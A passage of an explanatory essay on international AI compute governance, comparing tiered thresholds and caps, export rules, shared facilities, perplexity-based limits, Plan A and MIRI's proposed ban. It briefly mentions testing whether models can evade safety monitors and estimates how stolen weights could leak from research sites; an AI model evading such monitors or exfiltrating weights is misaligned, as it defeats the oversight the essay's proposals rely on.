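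Tiered thresholds and tiered caps can use the same numbers, such as 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and still be very different policies. Under tiered thresholds, any developer might have to report and test a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, get approval before training one above 10²⁶, and never exceed 10²⁷. Under tiered caps, the maximum might be 10²⁵ FLOP for developers in most states, 10²⁶ for those in approved states, and 10²⁷ for three leading developers.

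| Size of run (FLOP) | Tiered threshold: any developer | Tiered cap: three leaders | Tiered cap: approved states | Tiered cap: all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁴ | No special duties | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| 5×10²⁵ | Report and test | Legal | Legal | Prohibited |
| 3×10²⁶ | Prior approval | Legal | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| 2×10²⁷ | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

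A late entrant with a good enough safety plan can make the 3×10²⁶ FLOP run under the tiered threshold, but under the tiered cap it has to get itself or its country moved to a tier that allows a run that large, however good its plan is.

Existing laws use thresholds. SB 53, a transparency law that California adopted in 2025, starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It distinguishes between developers only in what they must disclose, so a small firm may train as large a model as a big one. Anthropic supported the 10²⁶ threshold, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss quite capable models, because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026),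 a Chinese news report. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

Better algorithms are another problem for tiered caps, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability, by about threefold a year on Epoch AI's estimate. A developer limited to a tenth of the leaders' compute could therefore match their present models in about two years, if it learned the same methods. The leaders would have built better models by then, so the lower tier would stay about two years behind, but it would eventually reach any particular ability. If the top tier exists because some models are too dangerous for most developers to build, the lower caps would have to keep falling.

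### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, connects four institutions through one incentive, access to advanced chips.

1. **Domestic regulation.** Companies would notify their government before a frontier run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do, and eventually they might need approval to begin. They would also have to protect their model weights better. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security for this, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met the third, which is the level for resisting organised cybercriminals. Auditors could look for secret runs by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared training. Regulators could later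 decide whether to authorise a model's release.
2. **An International AI Agency.** Modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, it would bring the domestic rules into line and monitor compliance. It would also promote research and the sharing of benefits. Belfield would build it out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** States without rules certified by the agency could not import state-of-the-art chips. The parties would give every chip a unique identity in a registry, record each change of owner, carry out random audits and later add security features to the chips themselves.
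4. **A US-led allied project.** A public-private partnership between the United States and its allies would make frontier training runs at heavily secured sites. It would start with a pilot, attract more investment if that went well, take in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

Domestic regulation and the Secure Chips Agreement are both forms of open licensing, the first for companies and the second for states. The allied project introduces the limit on the number of developers. Once that project had absorbed the other allied projects, the frontier would consist of it and whatever China has.

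Belfield sets no maximum number of developers, because he expects cost to exclude nearly everyone. He projected in 2024 that a frontier run could use 2×10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, ten thousand times the compute of GPT-4, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He says his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved a lot or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

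Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP is evidence of that kind of improvement. About 30,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of top speed, can do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A state could train one such model with roughly one in 700 of the world's frontier chips, so preventing this would mean keeping almost all of those chips out of its hands. On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for most of the international agreements that depend on verifying compute. A cluster of that size might not be enough to develop the model from scratch, because of all the experiments that come first, but a state that stole or copied the method could skip many of them.

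### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, four months after Belfield's paper, the United States tried something like the Secure Chips Agreement on its own. In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that sorted countries into three groups.

- The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
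- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo could in practice buy none.
- Everyone else, well over a hundred countries, got a national quota. India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were all in this middle group.

The basic quota was about 50,000 H100-class chips per country through 2027, with exemptions for small orders. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double its country's quota. A company that met American security standards could obtain up to 320,000 chips in one middle-group country, outside that country's quota. Large cloud companies from the favoured group could also build abroad under a general authorisation, but had to keep at least 75% of their computing power inside the group and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. The rule also controlled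 exports of weights from closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

This system set quotas on hardware and did not directly cap training runs, but the amount of hardware limits how large a run can be. The table assumes that all the chips work on a single run for 100 days at 40% of top speed.

| Allowance in the middle group | H100-class chips | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
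| Basic national quota | 50,000 | 1.7×10²⁶ |
| Quota after an agreement with Washington | 100,000 | 3.4×10²⁶ |
| One approved company in one country | 320,000 | 1.1×10²⁷ |

Even the basic quota would have allowed a training run larger than most of Anthropic's in 2026, so the quotas would hardly have stopped a determined middle-group government from training a strong model. They would have restricted everything around the final run, including the experiments, the commercial service and the number of firms that could try to train one.

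Countries in the middle group objected mostly to being placed there. Ten members of the European Union were in the favoured group and 17 were not, which split the EU's single market in two. The European Commission said on the day the rule was published that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member with American troops on its soil, pressed Washington to reconsider. Suppliers also objected. Nvidia attacked the rule as harmful to innovation, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries with an uncertain supply of American chips would turn to China.

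The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department's reasons included damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. The rule never operated, so nobody knows whether the quotas would have held. Its short life does show how quickly a published ranking creates opponents, including some among the ranking country's allies.

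The department had not issued the promised replacement by the end of 2025, and dealt with buyers individually instead. In November 2025 it authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company could receive more computing power than the old basic quota gave its whole country. In January 2026 the department began considering sales to China of the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Such deals avoid insulting countries with a published list, but they also leave a country with no rule to cite if Washington refuses a sale.

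### A third centre beside the United States and China

Some of the countries in the middle could build a frontier developer together instead of waiting for an allocation. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with real AI capabilities. Its 29 contributors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

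By one estimate, the US has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. A country outside the two leaders then has to choose between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind economically and militarily. If it adopts those models, the supplier can copy its data, raise prices or cut it off. Open models, which anyone can download, reduce the problem but don't remove it, because licences restrict their use and a government may forbid the release of the strongest ones.

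Pooling makes sense for training, which costs the same whether one country uses the model or twenty do. The cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the computing cluster behind it to cost $20.6 billion. They think no bridge power could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy.

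For hardware, they point to European plans for five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips by 2027. For staff, they note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure is weaker evidence of available staff than it sounds, since it includes people who left long ago for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return.

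Half a million chips would be a small number in an unrestricted race. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American leaders, had the equivalent of more than half a million H100s in December 2025, though newer chips in the gigafactories would each count for more than one H100. Even by the blueprint's account, keeping up with a moving frontier would probably need much more money. But if a compute cap stopped everyone from training above 10²⁷ FLOP, three gigafactories of H100-class chips could reach that limit in about 100 days. The partnership's largest training run would then be as big as the leaders', though it still couldn't match them in experiments.

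The blueprint contains no such cap, however, and its aim is to compete, so it would add a frontier developer. It might still reduce the eventual number if France, Canada, Japan and South Korea would otherwise each support a national company. In a negotiation over a short list of licensed developers, a working joint project would also give its members a claim to a place that none of them has separately.

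### A few facilities that several governments can stop

Another design would limit the number of sites instead of the number of firms. Most of the world's frontier compute would move into a few secure facilities under an international organisation, whose decision rules would at first be modelled on those of the European Coal and Steel Community. In the 1950s, six countries used that body to place industries essential to war under a common authority. Any number of teams could in principle work inside the facilities. The organisation could stop a dangerous project by withholding compute. Member states could also stop it themselves, by means ranging from shared off-switches to, in an extreme case, intervention by one state alone.

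The design extends a theory of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive lead, and that governments should turn this threat into a stable arrangement. Shared facilities would let states watch and interrupt each other's projects without missiles or spies. Supporters also point out that ordinary treaties can fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly kept a weapons programme of about 40,000 people, whose size Western intelligence misjudged until defectors described it. Inspecting a few known buildings is easier than searching a continent for hidden ones, although someone would still have to look for chips that never reached the shared facilities.

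The scale would be awkward. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier chips. Dividing half of them among five facilities would put about two million at each site, more than any single developer had at the end of 2025. Governments would have to hand over hardware that private companies own and use every day.

Giving every state a way to stop the work also makes mistakes more likely, since each additional government with an off-switch could misread a harmless experiment. Requiring the members to agree would weaken the protection against a slow or captured organisation, which is presumably why the design keeps unilateral action in reserve. Supporters suggest that France, Britain and the EU could start with an open coalition and announce in advance what they would intervene against. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept such a threat from weaker powers, at least until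 both are already frightened of the race.

### Limits that the leading developers set for themselves

The companies have started to discuss limits without waiting for a treaty. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that many of the people building AI think progress may need to slow, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned Washington to support an international framework for slowing development.

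In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th correct token (a word or part of a word) in a text of n tokens, then

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ  and  perplexity = e^loss

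A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would score 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the limit is a floor that developers promise not to go below until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Altman and Brockman adopted the idea a week later. Their limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

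The first of these omissions is urgent because of the pace of progress. OpenAI published the log-perplexity (the loss in the formula above) of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Models would have taken about eleven months at the old rate to reach a limit set 0.02 below the best current model, but would take about seven weeks at the new rate.

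Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, sets out with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

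| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A floor at 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A per-run compute cap can have the same flaw if it counts only pre-training. Kaplan adds that such a limit would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises another of Anthropic's worries, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

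Kaplan would replace the single number with three measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors based inside the companies would verify the results. These measurements are closer than training compute to what people fear, but a developer can estimate training compute before it builds the model and has to wait until afterward for a capability score.

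Outside analysts think a perplexity limit would help somewhat. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open models of equal perplexity over time and found that their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't take for granted, the limit could at most about halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the limit with reservations, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They use a deliberately silly example to show how easily a developer could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They also worry that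 discoveries could pile up unused during a pause and then produce a sudden jump when it ends or when someone steals them.

### Would such an agreement work as a licence list?

Unlike a licence, the agreement among incumbents that OpenAI proposes would restrict only its signatories, so a developer that refused to sign would gain an advantage. The number of frontier developers could even rise, because those behind would catch up while the leaders waited.

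American competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. Their case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of a coordinated slowdown and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had answered that OpenAI would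 not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Public statements of agreement are fairly weak evidence of a binding deal, but a detailed pact with a shared limit, a checker and penalties, which the proposal needs to work, would look much more like one.

Government backing could solve both problems. Altman has already connected the perplexity proposal to the White House Accords. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says laboratories agreed under the Accords to establish safety standards. If the US government made the companies' standard a condition for buying chips or renting large clusters, outsiders could no longer ignore it, and the voluntary pact would become a licensing system.

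That system would amount to open licensing if any competent developer could meet the standard. But the incumbents would have written the standard, and their measurements can't be compared even with each other, because each company uses its own data and its own way of dividing text into tokens. A newcomer can't show that it meets a limit defined on OpenAI's private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared dataset without much difficulty. A government that wanted to keep the list open would need one before giving the companies' limits legal force.

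## Licences for any developer that qualifies

Open licensing regulates how developers train near the compute cap without limiting how many can do so. The main argument for it is that issuing only a few licences could determine in advance who holds power. If AI systems come to do most of an economy's work and run its armed forces, the people who control those systems will hold most of the power. Supporters of open entry prefer to have capable developers in many countries, all under strict rules.

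The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published in July 2026. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and writes it as a year-by-year story. In the story, superintelligence (AI that is better than the best people at everything) would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but China and the United States agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the aim as "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence".

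### From an inventory of chips to open research

Under the agreement, each government first declares where its AI chips are and lets the other check. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how this would work in *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could order them to supply only licensed customers, and could send inspectors to make sure they comply. The governments would trace older chips through the sellers' records.

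The AI Futures Project thinks this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the other 1.5% is about 300,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if someone gathered them in one place. The chips the governments find go to licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors may enter.

Then everyone stops training large models for about six months in 2029, while finished models continue to serve customers. A complete stop is easier to check than a set of rules about training, because inspectors need only declarations and site visits, not access to anyone's code. Alexander says the monitoring equipment for the next stage would also take a year or two to develop. His main reason for not extending the pause indefinitely is that treaties collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years, so the plan has to get something done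 before its own treaty collapses.

Training resumes under what the plan calls Total Research Transparency. One of its supplements, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, sorts data centres into two types. Inference data centres run approved, finished models for customers. Companies train models and run experiments in research data centres. They still own the research centres, but these are grouped on campuses where American and Chinese auditors monitor everything. A database records the code, the experiments and the models' written reasoning, and anybody can request information from it. The model weights, some of the training data and a few technical settings stay hidden from everyone.

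Members of the public can also buy computing time on a research campus, with the same access to frontier models as the companies' own researchers. A university could use it to test a half-trained model. For a late entrant, this access matters more than a formal entry rule, because the entrant could read its competitors' methods and rent space in a secure facility instead of building one. But someone still has to decide who is licensed to buy chips. If the two governments were slow to approve new customers, they would be limiting the number of developers even without an official limit.

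Alexander expects existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek to do the training. They would work under a ceiling on capabilities rather than FLOP. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same rate until their models match top human experts in the mid-2030s. Development would then pause again while those models worked on alignment. Each government would supervise its own companies, with no global regulator. Developers from many countries could work at the frontier, but the two countries would largely set the rules. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, and Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

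### Why more developers, but closed weights

In Lawfare's *Scaling Laws Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, an interview from August 2026, Kokotajlo says that ideally there would be "more frontier AI companies rather than fewer". He cares even more that they are spread across several countries. He calls ten companies in one country "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them all. If developers were in several countries, he says, people whose own government uses AI for propaganda might still get honest answers from a foreign model, and companies would have to compete for users by giving them more control.

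In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the guest doesn't think having several developers is enough, because he worries that a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still get together and run everything. This is one reason for publishing the research. If a company trained its chatbot to favour a political candidate, outsiders could find the evidence in the training records. They could also check the regulator, since a company that lost its permission to train could point to a rival doing the same thing unpunished. Under open licensing, an applicant would need that kind of evidence to challenge a refusal.

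More developers usually means more racing, and Plan A tries to prevent this by making discoveries less valuable to the company that makes them. For example, many AI researchers think models are safer when they reason in words that people can read. But each company has an incentive to look for a more powerful method that lacks readable reasoning, in case a rival finds it first. If the company had to share the method immediately, it would gain little by finding it. This argument is sound for discoveries that must be shared, but a company would keep its customers, hardware and much of its training data to itself, and could still race to build those up.

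The supplement also considers two more secretive arrangements, and guesses how much algorithmic progress would leak out of the research sites under each.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | Progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total Research Transparency | Nearly everything is open to the public | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites; outsiders may get redacted reports | about 47% |
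| Algorithmic security | Only people who stay inside the site and cannot communicate with anyone outside | about 14% |

These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. If they are even roughly right, ordinary secrecy achieves little, because researchers still know the ideas when they leave work. The AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, so it accepts the extra leaks in exchange for public scrutiny. It admits that companies might avoid research that could make them look bad, and that the leading companies and much of the US government would probably dislike the arrangement.

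Publishing a model's weights would greatly help secret projects, because the weights are a finished model, whereas a published method is useful only to somebody who has the chips, data and staff to train a model with it. It would also make misuse easier, since anyone who has the weights can train away the model's safeguards. The plan therefore limits all the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection could still take a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in 12 days. With 1% of the connection, it would take about three years. This is the more realistic case, because the system publishes a copy of everything that leaves, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

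Tom Davidson, who proposed the Pre-Training Project, warns in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that as more companies and countries acquire the chips and the methods, more of them could break the agreement and start a secret intelligence explosion. The open research makes this worse, because companies would have to publish even the algorithms that governments then banned, and a cheat could use them all at once. Plan A's main protection is a threat to destroy the new chips if the deal breaks down. If that threat failed, the world would be more dangerous with thirty developers at the frontier than with three, at least for a while.

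Some readers would keep the research secret for a related reason. In a discussion of the plan's announcement, one argued that somebody will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run dangerous AI on modest hardware, and proposed sharing advanced knowledge only among researchers with security clearance. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to it if the political will appeared.

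### Is there a deal?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online soon after the plan appeared, supports sharing more knowledge about how companies train AI but rejects the surrounding agreement. It mainly objects that China and the United States could cripple each other's economies but would have no procedure for settling disagreements.

In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities after its release. This could be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American regulators want a ban. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In general, whatever most nations consider unsafe becomes illegal everywhere, with each nation's opinion weighted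 by its bargaining power.

The critic replies that international agreements exist to replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. The critic also doubts that the gap is accidental, because any tie-breaking rule that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China. Developers have reason to worry too, because they can't plan to meet licence conditions that two presidents might change in a phone call.

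Kokotajlo answered that his team had debated how much structure to include, and that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. He thinks that open research and a mutual threat would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each case without a set procedure. In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), a set of highlights from the podcast interview, he compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. That is more appealing than presidents shouting at each other, but the wartime allies had a common enemy and a clear goal, and they became rivals soon after they reached it.

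The critic also doubts that China would want the deal. Plan A assumes that China is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. The critic puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and isn't sure whether it will grow. China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, so its leaders may not believe they need such an invasive agreement to avoid decline. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken his argument about China, but added that a stronger China would give the United States more reason to sign, because the side that is falling behind wants a deal more. The critic accepted this. Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he would now start with serious regulation inside the United States, which he thinks would make an agreement with China more likely.

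The last objection concerns surveillance. If nearly all AI runs in data centres with monitoring equipment, and nearly everything people do involves AI, governments gain physical access to most of what people do. According to the critique, the plan's guarantee that nobody stores users' conversations covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while the plan would eventually allow up to a million times as many (100 billion) without that guarantee. The plan would also ban new advanced models with open weights, so people and companies could not run such models privately on their own machines.

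Kokotajlo thinks that surveillance would be worse under every alternative he has considered except a complete shutdown, because the other plans leave AI to fewer companies and countries. He also said that Plan A would work acceptably with far more private use and without the ban on open weights. Another commenter doubted that the participants would choose the version with privacy when they could agree on one without it. That objection is a problem for the whole case for open entry, because more developers protect the public only if they and their governments don't collude. Kokotajlo replied that several governments, some of them democracies, are still much better than one dictator.

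He is not confident about the plan as a whole. He told 80,000 Hours that its authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that even then there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### Auditing models, or certifying states

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a much simpler licensing system, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers use. The treaty would not limit the number of developers or, unlike MAGIC, exempt an international laboratory. Ideally, it would also cover military models.

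The outcome then depends on the audit. The institutes have to be convinced that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to pause development only if the institutes decide that it does. The proposal doesn't specify what happens when the institutes can't tell, which may be the usual result. The United Kingdom's institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. The treaty could therefore halt every large model or almost none, depending on whether doubt counts against the applicant.

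Governments would also have to accept each other's test results, because an institute may have the access and security clearance for the deepest tests only on models from its own country. China would be relying on American officials to fail American companies, and vice versa. A developer in a country with no institute would have nobody to test its model. Regional institutes could test it, but until they existed the developer might be unable to qualify, however safe its model was.

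*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues to certify states instead of companies. An International AI Organisation would set standards and certify each state whose regulation met them. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Companies would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, which Trager and colleagues suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud companies could refuse service to anyone without a licence.

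Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement uses the same incentive earlier, by withholding chips from states without certified rules. Restricting trade in AI products would also put pressure on states that have already bought their chips and don't need more for a while. If China and the United States both joined, an uncertified state would lose its main suppliers of AI and its largest export markets.

Any number of states can be certified, but companies may still be shut out. A government could meet the international standard and still license only one favoured domestic company, unless the standard also required it to treat applicants equally. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could also keep a military developer outside the system.

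### When only a few can afford to qualify

In practice, the number of developers that open licensing admits depends on the cost of a frontier run and of meeting the licence conditions. The table gives rough costs for 100-day runs on H100s working at 40% of their top speed, assuming that a chip costs $30,000 to buy or $2 an hour to rent. The last column uses an estimate in 80,000 Hours that the equipment for verifying a deal would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That range is applied only to the price of the chips, so the real figures would be somewhat higher.

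| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s | Buying the chips | Renting the chips | Verification equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,000 | $90 million | $14 million | $0.1–0.9 million |
| 10²⁶ | 30,000 | $900 million | $140 million | $0.9–9 million |
| 10²⁷ | 300,000 | $9 billion | $1.4 billion | $9–90 million |

The level of the ceiling therefore strongly affects who can enter. At these prices, renting the compute for a 2030 run of the size Belfield thought would exclude nearly everyone would cost almost $300 billion. With a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the largest legal run would cost about a fifth of what Abecassis and colleagues expect for the leading run of 2028, and less each year as chips improved. Many companies and governments could afford that, so open licensing under a fixed cap might well lead to dozens of licences.

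Besides the final training run, a developer has to pay for staff, data and a great many experiments. Plan A would reduce the cost of experiments by publishing everyone's results, but it would make entry more expensive in other ways. It deliberately holds back new algorithms so that most progress comes from using more compute, which only rich companies can buy in quantity, and it raises the compute cap over time. This would work against Kokotajlo and his colleagues' aim of having many companies at the frontier.

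Verification equipment would add little to an individual developer's costs, although the first set would cost several billion dollars worldwide. Security is a much harder condition to meet. Plan A requires developers to protect weights against the best-equipped governments, while Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reliably keep out organised criminals. A regulator that applied the Plan A standard strictly from the first day might have no qualified applicants. Relaxing it only for existing developers would amount to grandfathering.

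Waiting for approval is expensive too. If the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues expect in 2028 lasts five years, it loses about $340 million in value each month. That is more than the verification equipment would cost, even at 1% of the cluster's price. An established company can use the chips to serve customers while the auditors work. A newcomer with no customers yet has to rent them out or leave them idle.

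Governments could lower these costs by paying for the audits, setting deadlines for decisions, or building a secure site and renting space in it to anyone with an acceptable safety plan, much as Plan A's research campuses would. An applicant would still have to show that its model was safe, but it would no longer need several billion dollars before anyone looked at its application.

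## Rejecting licences: an equal ban, or no mandatory limit

Some people reject a list of licensed developers because they think nobody should train the most powerful models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, has drafted a detailed ban. Others reject both the list and any mandatory limit because they think developers should not need a government's permission to train these models. They include free-market institutes, many developers of open models and the Trump administration.

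### MIRI's agreement

The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The table shows what the draft's limits would mean in practice, with rough costs that assume H100s are rented at $2 an hour and run at 40% of top speed.

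| Training | Rule | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to $14,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than $1.4 million |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than $140,000 |

Between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running them, so existing chatbots would stay online. Nobody could take back the open models people had already downloaded, but the limit on post-training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit abilities, but nobody can predict those before training. They set the compute limit low to allow for better algorithms.

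A small company or a university could afford the largest legal run, so this ceiling would not restrict training to a few rich developers. But before using more than 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit the training code and data, use only methods on an official whitelist, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

A compute limit alone would not hold for long. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP models in a little over four years. The agreement therefore restricts research into:

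- much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI
- ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Governments could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the halt last. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which is few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

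The agreement mostly restricts training, not the use of finished models. In August 2025 its drafters thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to do research that would speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is less safe in late 2026, when Kaplan proposes measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research at each company. If finished models can do much of this research, a halt would also need controls on how people use them, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

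A state could not escape the ban by refusing to sign. Members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them, and would need authorisation even to sell it other fairly modern chips. It could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the drafters suggest members could end this too. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger action to disrupt the project.

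The ban is this severe because one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### The same ban, but two countries in charge

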